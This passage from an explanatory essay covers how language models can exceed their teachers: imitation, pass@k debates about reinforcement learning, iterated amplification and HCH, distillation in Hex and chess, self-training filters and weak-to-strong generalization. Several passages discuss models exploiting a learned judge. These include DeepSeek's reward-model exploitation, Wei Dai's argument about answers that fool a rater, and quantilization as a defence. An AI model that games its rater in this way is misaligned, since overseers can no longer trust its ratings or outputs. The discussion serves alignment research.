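Qwen picked up some of Gemini's knowledge. Its use of the harness's recipe for multi-step calculations rose from 31% to 76% of runs. But planning errors rose from about 1% of its failures to nearly 15%. In one payroll audit, it wrote the correct output, viewed it 29 times and never submitted it.

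When Yu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the basic harness, success rose from 29.2% to 35.5%, even though planning errors increased there too. They conclude that the adapted harness depended on how Qwen worked before fine-tuning. Qwen had copied Gemini's way of planning without being able to carry it out, and no longer suited that harness.

On-policy correction avoided most of this. An automated agent finds the turn where one of the weaker model's own runs went wrong, and the expert rewrites only that turn. As in DAgger, the expert's advice therefore covers situations that the copy gets itself into. After training on about 400 corrected runs and about 50 of its own successes, Qwen reached 79.7%, a gain of 1.7 points, and planning errors stayed below 2% of its failures. The gain is small enough to be partly luck, so it is safer to conclude only that correction did not hurt performance,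 while full imitation hurt it a lot. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. More thorough training might have taught Qwen to both imitate Gemini's plans and carry them out.

### How often does the base model already succeed?

A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve problems that used to be beyond it, or it may now reliably solve problems that it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these with a measure called pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its expected pass@$k$ on that problem is

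$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is about four times as good on a single attempt, but the base model can solve a wider range of problems if given a hundred attempts.

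*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

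The base model may have reached some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. It had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 5 of 6 in AIME. The programming results showed the same pattern, and programs that have to pass a set of tests are much harder to guess.

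They also found that a small model DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the reasoning of R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that this kind of training, called distillation, can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, at least as people practised it at the time, mostly made better use of those the model already had.

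More recent work has found much the same in short training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although the problems were fairly easy.

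The same researchers looked for changes inside a similar small model. Reinforcement learning had mainly strengthened internal features connected with formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. Strengthening those features directly in the original model reproduced about 80% of the improvement. But much of the improvement came from presenting answers in a form the grader accepted. When the researchers ignored formatting, neither reinforcement learning nor strengthening the features changed accuracy much. Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy on this measure from 30.0% to 40.8%.

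### What would count as a new ability?

In principle, reinforcement learning can make an answer more likely only if the model already has some chance of producing it. This rules out little, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Whether a base model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts we allow, and nobody can use an ability that takes a billion attempts to appear.

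Suppose a solution has 200 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would produce a complete solution about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99.5%, 37% of attempts succeed. The model could already do each step, but in practice it has gained the ability to solve the problem. It couldn't have learned this reliability from the 200-step problem, since it would almost never have earned a reward. It could have learned it from five-step problems, which it already solved 59% of the time.

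If the base model already produces valid solutions within a practical number of attempts, it seems reasonable to say that reinforcement learning made an existing ability reliable. The case for a new ability is stronger if the base model fails even with far more attempts than the trained model needs, and if the trained model can use the same method on problems unlike those in its training.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning could meet this standard. In 2025, Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even after extensive sampling. However, it is hard to rule out that the method for solving these problems was already in an ordinary language model's pretraining data.

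In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by creating all the pretraining data themselves. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language where certain strings of letters can be replaced with a single letter. For example, the rules might allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a given letter using at most 256 tokens. On all but the easiest level, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit.

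The base model solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps. For instance, it turned "bae" straight into "a", which it had never seen done in pretraining.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own attempts that reached the right answer. The model improved faster at first, then levelled off. A successful attempt can include invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and the model learns to copy those too. GRPO also uses failed attempts at the same problem, so it makes a bad step less likely if that step appears mostly in failures.

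The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on a task of simplifying logical circuits. The model first learned single steps by imitation, then was tested on four levels of longer problems, with 40 problems per level. After imitation alone, it rarely solved a problem even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels within 16 attempts per problem. It also correctly applied a shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, though it had neither seen the shortcut in a demonstration nor needed it in training.

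This is good evidence that training with reward can teach a model methods that the base model doesn't have in practice. But the length limit partly explains the result. The base model knew all the steps, and with room to write them out, it might have solved many of the same problems slowly.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested when reinforcement learning can combine skills in this way. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each model could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a test problem that required a sequence of both, even in 64 attempts.

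Reinforcement learning did nothing for two of the three models. The third model's single-attempt success rate rose from 0% to 48%. Qu found that this model had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems, which was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. A hundred worked examples of combined operations made a similar difference to the other two. One of them then solved 6% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 45% after it. Models that had never learned the second operation didn't improve.

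Imitation seems to determine where reinforcement learning can start, and reinforcement learning can then take the model some way past that point. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved before, because the reward gave credit for partial progress. It also argues that models sometimes fail to learn from a problem even when they get rewards for it.

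Agents also depend on the skills they had before reinforcement learning. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 basic skills in a model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Skills that were rare before this training mostly stayed rare. The model improved largely by choosing and combining its existing skills better.

Even if reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce, the model could still come to outperform the people it imitates. In the earlier example of a test with shared misconceptions, low-temperature sampling made the model repeat the popular mistake every time. Rewarding correct answers would instead make it more likely to give the right answer, which only a minority of people gave. The extra information comes from the grader. For a school test, the grader is an answer key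 written by people, but a program like Lean can confirm a proof that no person has seen.

Lean also makes a high pass@$k$ useful. If a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, a mathematician can run it 1,000 times and keep the proof that Lean accepts. A doctor who gets 1,000 different diagnoses, one of them correct, has no similar way to identify the correct one.

### Text or experience?

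Researchers who think that most ability comes from predicting text can argue that it gives a model far more information to learn from than reinforcement learning does. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model can gain up to 16 bits from each token early in pretraining and a few bits per token later on. In reinforcement learning, a grade of right or wrong provides at most one bit, even for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. Predicting a text of that length would provide 30,000 bits at three bits per token.

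But bits of information aren't equally useful. Most of the bits in a text concern wording and incidental facts, while a single bit may show that a whole approach to a problem works. The comparison still helps explain why reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model. Pachocki's proposal to compare AI developers by their pretraining loss also fits the view that prediction matters most.

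Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, credits imitation and reinforcement learning more equally. In this account, imitation gives a model its general understanding but also trains it to guess confidently when it lacks the answer, because a confident guess usually resembles the right answer more than "I don't know" does. Reinforcement learning then makes the model reliable and better at recognizing when it lacks the answer, because unfounded claims lead to wrong answers and lost rewards. Vedder adds that most training computation now goes into reinforcement learning. That shows developers expect further gains from it, but doesn't establish where the models' existing abilities came from.

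In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that learning from experience must replace imitation. The obvious precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games.

Sutton has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed think that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. A model that stops learning when its training ends can't make those updates, whether it was trained by imitation or by reward.

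The experiments with language models don't yet support doing without imitation. R1-Zero skipped the fine-tuning but still relied on pretraining, the Llama model needed some fine-tuning before it could learn from rewards, and Qu's models made no progress without a few successes to build on. The StarCraft results were similar. These results don't refute Sutton and Silver, because their claim is about what will matter most in the long run. If a model can eventually learn more from its own attempts than people have ever written down, human text may become a shrinking share of what it knows.

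### When nobody can check the answer

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that models improve less at tasks without checkable answers. Consistent with this, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned only from checkable tasks, did less well at writing and open-ended questions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that learning from checkable tasks helps much less with general question answering than with checkable reasoning.

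When a model's work can't be checked by rules, developers can train a second model to judge it and use the judgments as rewards. DeepSeek did this for R1, training the second model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. This second model also learns by imitation, and the model it grades can learn to exploit its mistakes. DeepSeek found that longer training on these rewards could lead to such exploitation, so it used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. For mathematics and programming, it graded answers with rules instead.

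This limit matters less if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over well to other work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (September 2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said models could become extremely good at everything that people turn into a benchmark or a training task but remain less capable at real work. Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

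A model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because the parts of the work it does badly slow down the rest. John Schulman, who led the work on learning from human feedback behind ChatGPT, agreed that this could happen, and said models sometimes have worse judgement than people or can't check their own work well enough. Charlie O'Neill, of the company Baseten, was less sure about the method itself, and wondered how far today's combination of language models and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

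## How is amplification meant to lift an imitator above the person it copies?

Reinforcement learning needs someone or something to grade the answers, and on many questions nobody can. Paul Christiano proposed improving an imitator without a grader by having it keep copying a person who gets better help each time. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* describes this as training on people's demonstrations of how to divide a task into simpler ones, instead of on correct answers or a reward function.

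### One round at a time

The process starts with ordinary imitation. Suppose a careful researcher, Nora, answers many questions, spending 15 minutes on each, and a model $M_0$ learns to answer as she does. At best, $M_0$ answers about as well as Nora does in 15 minutes. But it is much faster, and she can run as many copies of it as she likes.

Nora then answers new questions with the help of $M_0$. She sends it subquestions, reads the replies and writes her own answer. If she delegates well, her answers will be better than the ones she wrote alone. A new model, $M_1$, learns to imitate the pair, giving directly the answer that Nora and $M_0$ would have reached together. Nora then works with $M_1$, another model learns to imitate that pair, and so on.

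Hubinger writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model $M$. Imitative amplification means repeatedly training the model to imitate its own amplified version:

$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$$

This is consistent with the proof that a faithful copy can't beat its best demonstrator, because the demonstrator is now Nora working with $M_0$, not just Nora. $M_1$ still does no better than the two of them together, but that ceiling keeps rising as long as better helpers lead to better answers. The copy also has to preserve the gain, which is a separate question.

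Nora doesn't have to write every training answer herself. Hubinger notes that the model can sometimes take the human's place, for example when it is confident.

### One question, twelve people

Suppose a village school has to replace its old gas boiler and asks Nora whether a heat pump would cost more than a new boiler over 15 years. She divides the question into three, and the people who receive those divide them again:

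- Will a heat pump cost the school more than a new gas boiler over 15 years?
  - How much heat does the school use in a year?
    - How much gas did it burn last year? (100,000 kWh)
    - What share of that energy did the old boiler deliver as heat? (80%)
  - What would it cost to supply 80,000 kWh of heat a year for 15 years with a new gas boiler?
    - What does the boiler cost to buy and install? ($20,000)
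    - What share of the gas's energy does it deliver as heat? (90%)
    - What does gas cost? ($0.06 per kWh)
  - What would it cost to supply the same heat with a heat pump?
    - What does the heat pump cost to buy and install? ($60,000)
    - How much heat does it deliver per kWh of electricity? (3 kWh)
    - What does electricity cost? ($0.21 per kWh)

The people in the middle do some arithmetic and report 80,000 kWh, $100,000 and $144,000. Nora answers that the heat pump would cost $44,000 more. She never had to find out how efficient boilers are, and the person who looked up the price of gas didn't need to know that anyone was considering a heat pump.

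That ignorance can also cause mistakes. The person asked about electricity might give the household price, when the school has a contract at 9 cents. At the contract price, the heat pump would cost $96,000 over 15 years and be the cheaper choice. The answer would be wrong because one question left out a few words, even though nobody in the tree made an obvious error.

### The tree at the end of the process

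In training, a model takes the place of everyone below Nora. Suppose the rounds continue until imitating the amplified model no longer changes it. The model is then a fixed point:

$$M^* = \mathrm{Amp}(M^*)$$

We can repeatedly replace the $M^*$ on the right with $\mathrm{Amp}(M^*)$. $M^*$ answers as Nora would if she could consult $M^*$, which answers as Nora would if she could consult $M^*$, and so on. The full expansion is HCH, a tree with a copy of Nora at every node.

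Real training wouldn't reach HCH. Hubinger specifies that imitative amplification leads to HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A comment on Christiano's original post similarly argues that each level needs its own training run, so reaching the limit would take infinitely many runs.

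The condition about all possible inputs matters because answering questions in the tree produces new ones. A model may imitate Nora well on the questions in its training data, but the subquestions of subquestions can be quite unlike them. The same problem made the imitating kart driver fall off the track.

The fixed-point equation can also have many solutions. If Nora always passed the question on unchanged and repeated the reply, any model would satisfy the equation, including one that always answers "no". To avoid this, people in the tree have to answer what they can and otherwise ask something simpler, so that every chain of questions ends.

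### How much thinking is in a tree?

Suppose each person asks ten subquestions and the tree has five levels below the root. The number of workers is

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + 10^3 + 10^4 + 10^5 = 111{,}111$$

With 15 minutes each, they do about 27,800 hours of thinking, or roughly 14 working years. If everyone on a level works at the same time, the answer is ready after six 15-minute periods, or 90 minutes.

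Training is supposed to make this practical. $M_0$ stands for one person, $M_1$ for a tree of 11 people, and $M_5$ for the whole tree of 111,111. If each of these six models needed 10,000 example answers, people would spend 15,000 hours writing them, a little over half the hours that people in the real tree would spend on a single question. $M_5$ could then answer further questions in seconds, provided that each model copied its target perfectly.

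The tree's 14 years of thinking consist mostly of isolated 15-minute sessions, because about 90% of the workers are on the bottom level, where they get a small question and no help. The main dispute about HCH is whether these sessions can replace one person's 14 years of study. Communication also takes time. Someone in the middle of the tree reads one question, writes ten, reads ten answers and writes one, which leaves 41 seconds per message even if they do no other thinking.

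The 90-minute figure applies only if everyone sends all ten subquestions at once. But in the school example, Nora needed to know how much heat the school uses before she could ask what supplying that heat would cost. If every subquestion had to wait for the previous answer, no two people would work at the same time, and the tree would take more than three years of continuous work.

Workers also have to wait for their answers, and it isn't obvious what should happen to their 15 minutes while they do. Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, considers three solutions in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The clock could stop, but that gives workers extra time to think, which breaks the rule that nobody thinks for long. A new worker could take over after each reply, which is the solution Ought prefers, but that worker would know only what the previous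 one wrote down. Or workers could leave a simple program for combining the replies, which limits what they can do with the replies.

The count also assumes that every answer is correct and that no question repeats. If 1% of answers are wrong, the tree contains about 1,100 wrong answers, and the people who receive them have to notice the errors. Even if everyone below does well, a mistake by the person at the top makes the final answer wrong. But many questions will repeat across branches, so Ought suggests storing answers and reusing them.

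### Changing the rules

Ought's list includes a version without branches, in which people work on the question one after another. Each person has 15 minutes, sees the previous person's partial answer and is told how many people are still to come. The total time can be any length, as long as people can read and write the partial answers quickly enough. Branching adds parallel work, and a budget keeps it finite. Each worker has a limited number of calls and decides how many to pass on with each subquestion.

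Message length matters too, because short messages leave out context. With longer messages, Nora could have explained that the electricity was for a school with its own contract. But longer messages take more time to read, and the model has to imitate the person correctly on a much wider range of inputs. They also leave more room for text that misleads its reader, who may then pass the misleading argument on to others.

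Some data is too long to fit in a message, so Ought uses pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. To sort a list of a million names, a worker can ask for each half to be sorted and then for the sorted halves to be merged, without seeing the whole list. The tree couldn't sort such a list without pointers, because nobody could read it in 15 minutes. In principle, pointers let the tree carry out any computation, although someone still has to work out which computation to run.

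In the basic version of HCH, a worker answers only once. In strong HCH, the person who asked can return to the same worker with follow-up questions and can give others a pointer to that worker. This loosens the time limit considerably, since a worker who spends 15 minutes on each of 40 messages has ten hours to understand the problem. But nobody can return a real person to an earlier state of mind, so Ought would give each follow-up and the written record to a new worker, losing any understanding the previous worker hadn't written down.

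Ought also describes trees in which answers can be revised. If a later worker corrects the price of electricity, the system marks every answer that depended on it as out of date. Workers don't have to get everything right the first time, but the system needs a way to choose which of the 111,111 answers to improve next.

Choosing better people to imitate is another way to raise the ceiling. According to Hubinger, imitative amplification can be performance competitive if a human can always break a task they can't solve into easier ones. This only has to be true of the people who supply the training data, so a developer could select a few people who are unusually good at dividing questions, train them for months, and use imitations of them at every position in the tree.

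### Imitating a person or pleasing one

Another kind of amplification has the model write an answer and asks Nora, with her helpers, to rate it. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated answers more likely. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, compares this approval-based method with imitation. If $r(X,Y)$ is the rating of answer $X$ to question $Y$, each update changes the model in proportion to

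$$r(X,Y)\,\nabla \log p(X \mid Y)$$

where $\nabla \log p(X \mid Y)$ is the direction of change that makes $X$ more likely.

In a comment on the post, Christiano said that reinforcement learning was usually the intended method of distillation. So the purely imitative version, though easier to analyse, isn't quite what its inventor had in mind.

There are good reasons to prefer ratings to imitation. A model may be too weak to imitate a large tree, and a partial imitation can be worse than a simpler answer of its own. Qwen, for example, copied Gemini's way of planning but couldn't carry it out. People can also recognise good work they couldn't have produced. William_S expects that a system trained partly on ratings could learn to divide problems better than the people it started from, but warns that many rating-based updates could make it behave very differently from them.

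The model now learns to give any answer that gets a high rating, even one that fools the rater. Suppose Nora rates good answers 8 out of 10 but would give a 10 to a particular answer that exploits a gap in her understanding, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing it. If Nora would never write that answer, a good copy of her would hardly ever write it either. A model trained on her ratings will eventually write it by chance, get a 10 and become slightly more likely to write it again. The commenter Wei Dai argued that, with enough training, the model would become very likely to give such answers. DeepSeek saw a version of this when longer training led its model to exploit the model that judged it.

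William_S agreed that this was a problem, but hoped that the judge could think harder as the model tries more answers, or could reject anything doubtful, even though that would mean losing many good answers. The danger is narrower than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the judge rates each answer separately and the model gets no reward for what happens later.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) distinguishes two foundations of Christiano's work in the 2010s. One is the intuition that it should be possible to build agents that do only what their supervisors would want, and so wouldn't lie to them. The other is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the set of methods for building such agents. Wei Dai objects to the step between the two, because an agent that gets high ratings may not do what its supervisors want.

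Imitation may not entirely avoid the problem of searching for answers that please a judge. Nora can ask her helpers how to approach a hard question before she divides it, and they can spend as long on that as on the question itself. But they will suggest approaches that people like Nora would think of. The obvious way to find better ones is to have the helpers write a million approaches, rate them all and choose the highest-rated. A model that imitates Nora would learn to do the same, which would bring that search back inside the tree.

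William_S argued that imitation by default allows the person to do anything, including search through every possible answer. With unlimited computing power and perfect distillation, the imitative and approval-based versions would then give the same highest-rated answer. Wei Dai objected that if the person searches only a little, a good imitator should also search only a little. William_S replied that such a limit might be hard to combine with high ability, and that researchers still had to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

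A larger search is much more likely to select a bad approach. If one approach in a million is bad but fools the judge into rating it highest, the best-rated of ten will be bad about once in 100,000 searches, but the best-rated of a million will be bad 63% of the time. Wei Dai suggested quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top-rated answers instead of taking the best one. If Nora chose from the top 1%, she would pick a bad approach about once in 10,000 searches, however many approaches her helpers wrote. But she would also usually miss the best approach, which the search was meant to find.

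### The comparison with Go

Christiano has compared amplification to AlphaGo Zero. Search corresponds to amplification, and training the network to predict the moves selected by search corresponds to distillation. Search greatly improves play in Go, which shows that using a network many times can produce much better decisions than using it once.

But the search can rely on the rules of Go. Nora has no such rules for checking whether her three subquestions cover everything that matters to the school, or whether she has combined the answers correctly. AlphaGo Zero could also start from random moves, but amplification has to start with a person who already knows how to ask useful subquestions, because random ones wouldn't help answer the question.

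The search also optimizes for winning, so it is a poor model for a system that is supposed to inherit human judgement. Christiano has acknowledged that using such a search to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't keep a system aligned with what people want. The hope is that letting a well-meaning person think for longer would keep it aligned.

The most serious difference is that every game of Go has a result. If AlphaGo Zero overrates a certain kind of position, it loses games from there, and training corrects the mistake. Suppose Nora wrongly believes heat pumps don't work in cold weather. Every copy of her in the tree believes it too, so asking more of them won't help unless one of them has a reason to look it up. The model can then match the tree perfectly and still be wrong. Some subquestions have answers that can be checked, such as how much gas the school burned last year,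 and Lean can check each step of a mathematical proof. But the tree has no equivalent check on whether Nora gave the school good advice.

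## Does copying the amplified system back into one model keep the gain?

Nora and her helpers are slow, so each round of amplification ends by distilling their work into a single model. That model improves from one round to the next only if working as a group adds more capability than the copying loses.

Copying can lose much of the gain because some answers take a lot of work and have no known shortcut. Thousands of people could factor a large number by each trying different divisors, but a model that has to print the factors immediately would need a quick method, and nobody has published one for large numbers. Even when a shortcut exists, the model may learn it imperfectly, especially for cases that were rare in its training data. Because this model becomes the helper in the next round, its mistakes can end up in the next set of training answers.

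Copying sometimes loses very little, though. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a network to copy a search program that played Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The program ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. After training on 400,000 positions, most of them from its own games, the network won 87 of 162 games against the program.

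They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the original. Guidance made the search about half as fast, but it helped far more than doubling the original's simulations, which would have raised its win rate only to 56%. Repeating the cycle is called expert iteration, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much the same way. In each round, the search limits how good the network can become.

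### Learning without the right answers

The search in Hex can use the rules to tell who won each simulated game. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested whether a similar loop works without any such measure of success, using five small computing problems. One is like having 64 numbered boxes, each containing the number of the box to open next, and working out which box you reach after a given number of steps. The others involved following a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, finding the shortest path through a network, and working out which group of connected points a given point belongs to.

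The model had access to the contents of every box, but it was not given the correct answer to any question that took more than one step. It learned from a system that split questions into shorter ones. To find where 40 steps lead, the system used the model to find where 20 steps lead, and then where another 20 lead from there. The model learned to give the final answer directly, which made it more useful to the system on longer questions.

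Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with training the same kind of model on correct answers. The models trained by amplification solved all five problems, using at most modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question.

However, a program the researchers had written, rather than a person, decided how to divide each question. The program always received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as what is written on the slip in a particular box. The researchers also chose training questions that covered every subquestion that would come up. The results therefore show that a model can learn a good way of dividing problems, but not that people can find one for the problems they care about, as the researchers point out.

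A second model learned to imitate the program's way of dividing questions, using between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the problem. Learning directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. A difference that large would matter a great deal if a person had to divide the questions, although realistic problems would probably need many more examples than these did.

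The model was always less accurate than the system it was copying, and small losses can add up. Suppose each answer depends on two subanswers, either of which can spoil it, and each round of copying loses 1% of the correct answers. If $p_d$ is the model's accuracy on questions at level $d$, then

$$p_{d+1} = 0.99\,p_d^2$$

An accuracy of 99% at the first level falls to 97% at the second and 73% at the fifth, the level of the 40-step question. In the experiment, the model kept practising easier questions while it learned harder ones, so its mistakes on the easier ones could become rarer. A developer who froze each model before training the next would lose that benefit.

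### How close a copy can get

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to imitate the chess engine Stockfish. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. They then trained the transformers to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without looking at how the opponent might reply.

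| Player | Rating in a tournament between programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network is about 27 times as fast as the engine it copied, and its Lichess rating against people was 2895, which is grandmaster level. But in the tournament it was rated 412 points below the engine, so it would score only about 9% against it. Increasing the network from 136 to 270 million parameters added just 40 points. Chess masters who looked at its games found that it usually lost to other programs through a single tactical blunder. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the network sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish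 choose the move.

How much the copy keeps depends on what it copies. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks to predict the value of each move, the value of the position, or only Stockfish's best move, and then had them play each other. These are their ratings relative to the network that learned only the best move:

| What the network learned to predict | Trained on the same games | Trained on the same number of examples |
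|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

Learning the value of each move provides about 30 examples per position, which is the only reason it looks much better at first. With equal numbers of examples, both kinds of value work about equally well, while copying only the best move produces a player around 250 points weaker. A record of the best move doesn't include how good the alternatives were, or whether the choice mattered. Anthony and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in Hex, where a network that learned how often the search had explored each move was 50 points stronger than one that learned only the search's final choice. Imitating people has the same disadvantage, because Nora writes down her answer but not how good the answers she rejected would have been.

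Rare positions also mattered. Ruoss and colleagues found that a small network solved 50% of the puzzles when trained on positions as often as they occur in real games, and 83% when every distinct position had equal weight. Another small network was rated 2054 at ordinary chess but only 1539 at a version with shuffled starting positions.

A better teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better copy. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move barely changed the puzzle score of a small network trained to imitate it (83.3%, compared with 84.0%). If the copy limits performance, adding more helpers to the tree may be wasted effort.

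### What a filter adds

A model can also be its own teacher. Suppose a model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f(y \mid x)$, and then trains on an endless supply of its own answers. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, and they already do, so nothing changes. Now suppose we keep only the answers that pass a check, where $c(x,y)$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training data then follow

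$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{f(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} f(y' \mid x)\,c(x,y')}$$

If the model is right 30% of the time and a perfect check removes the wrong answers, all of the remaining data are right. The model wrote those answers, but the information about which ones to keep came from the check.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a loop like this to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to reason before it answers. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning on 9,741 common-sense questions. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to the known correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. Accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly, 73.0% for a model 30 times larger, and 89% for people.

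Zelikman and colleagues point out that this method is close to reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and the model likewise learns nothing from questions it never gets right. They got around this limit by giving the model the correct answer and asking it to explain why the answer is right, which uses even more information from the answer key.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning. If a model reasons soundly on 40% of true-or-false questions and guesses on the rest, half the guesses will be right, so 30 of every 70 answers that pass a check of the final answer come from guessing. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) found that STaR gave no meaningful improvement on logic problems for this reason, and that also checking the reasoning steps made self-training effective.

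A model without an answer key can train on its own majority answers. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), a model answers each question many times, then trains on all the reasoning that led to its most common answer. This distils the vote into a single attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement with voting showed that the possible gain is substantial. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.14% when majority answers replace correct ones, slightly less than the gain with correct answers.

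But voting adds no information that the model didn't already have. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continuing to reward the model's most likely answer drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether or not it is right. Once all the attempts agree, voting can't improve them. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) found that such training also makes alternative correct solutions harder to sample. Adding a reward for novel reasoning gave a small model a single-attempt score of 17.1% on a later year's AIME problems, compared with 4.6% under an earlier voting method. Researchers still disagree about when training without labels works, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that some reported gains may come from test questions that were already in the training data.

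Without a filter, repeatedly training a model on its own output can make it worse. The argument that nothing changes assumed unlimited data. In a sample of 100 examples, an answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing, and a model trained on that sample may stop giving it. Later rounds are then unlikely to bring it back. Researchers call this decline model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) observed it in transformers that calculated properties of matrices and in language models that summarised news, and found that even imperfect checks could prevent it.

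That is encouraging for amplification, because Nora can reject answers that look wrong to her even without an answer key. But a theoretical study, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), found that whether filtering helps depends partly on the checker's bias. Because Nora has a mistaken belief about heat pumps in cold weather, she would throw out the correct answers about them in every round.

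### Students that beat their teachers

Sometimes a copy does better than the system it copies. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned small language models on correct labels for a task, had them label new examples, and then fine-tuned much larger models on those labels. The larger models nearly always beat their teachers. To measure by how much, Burns and colleagues also trained the larger model on correct labels, as a ceiling, and calculated the share of the gap that the student recovered:

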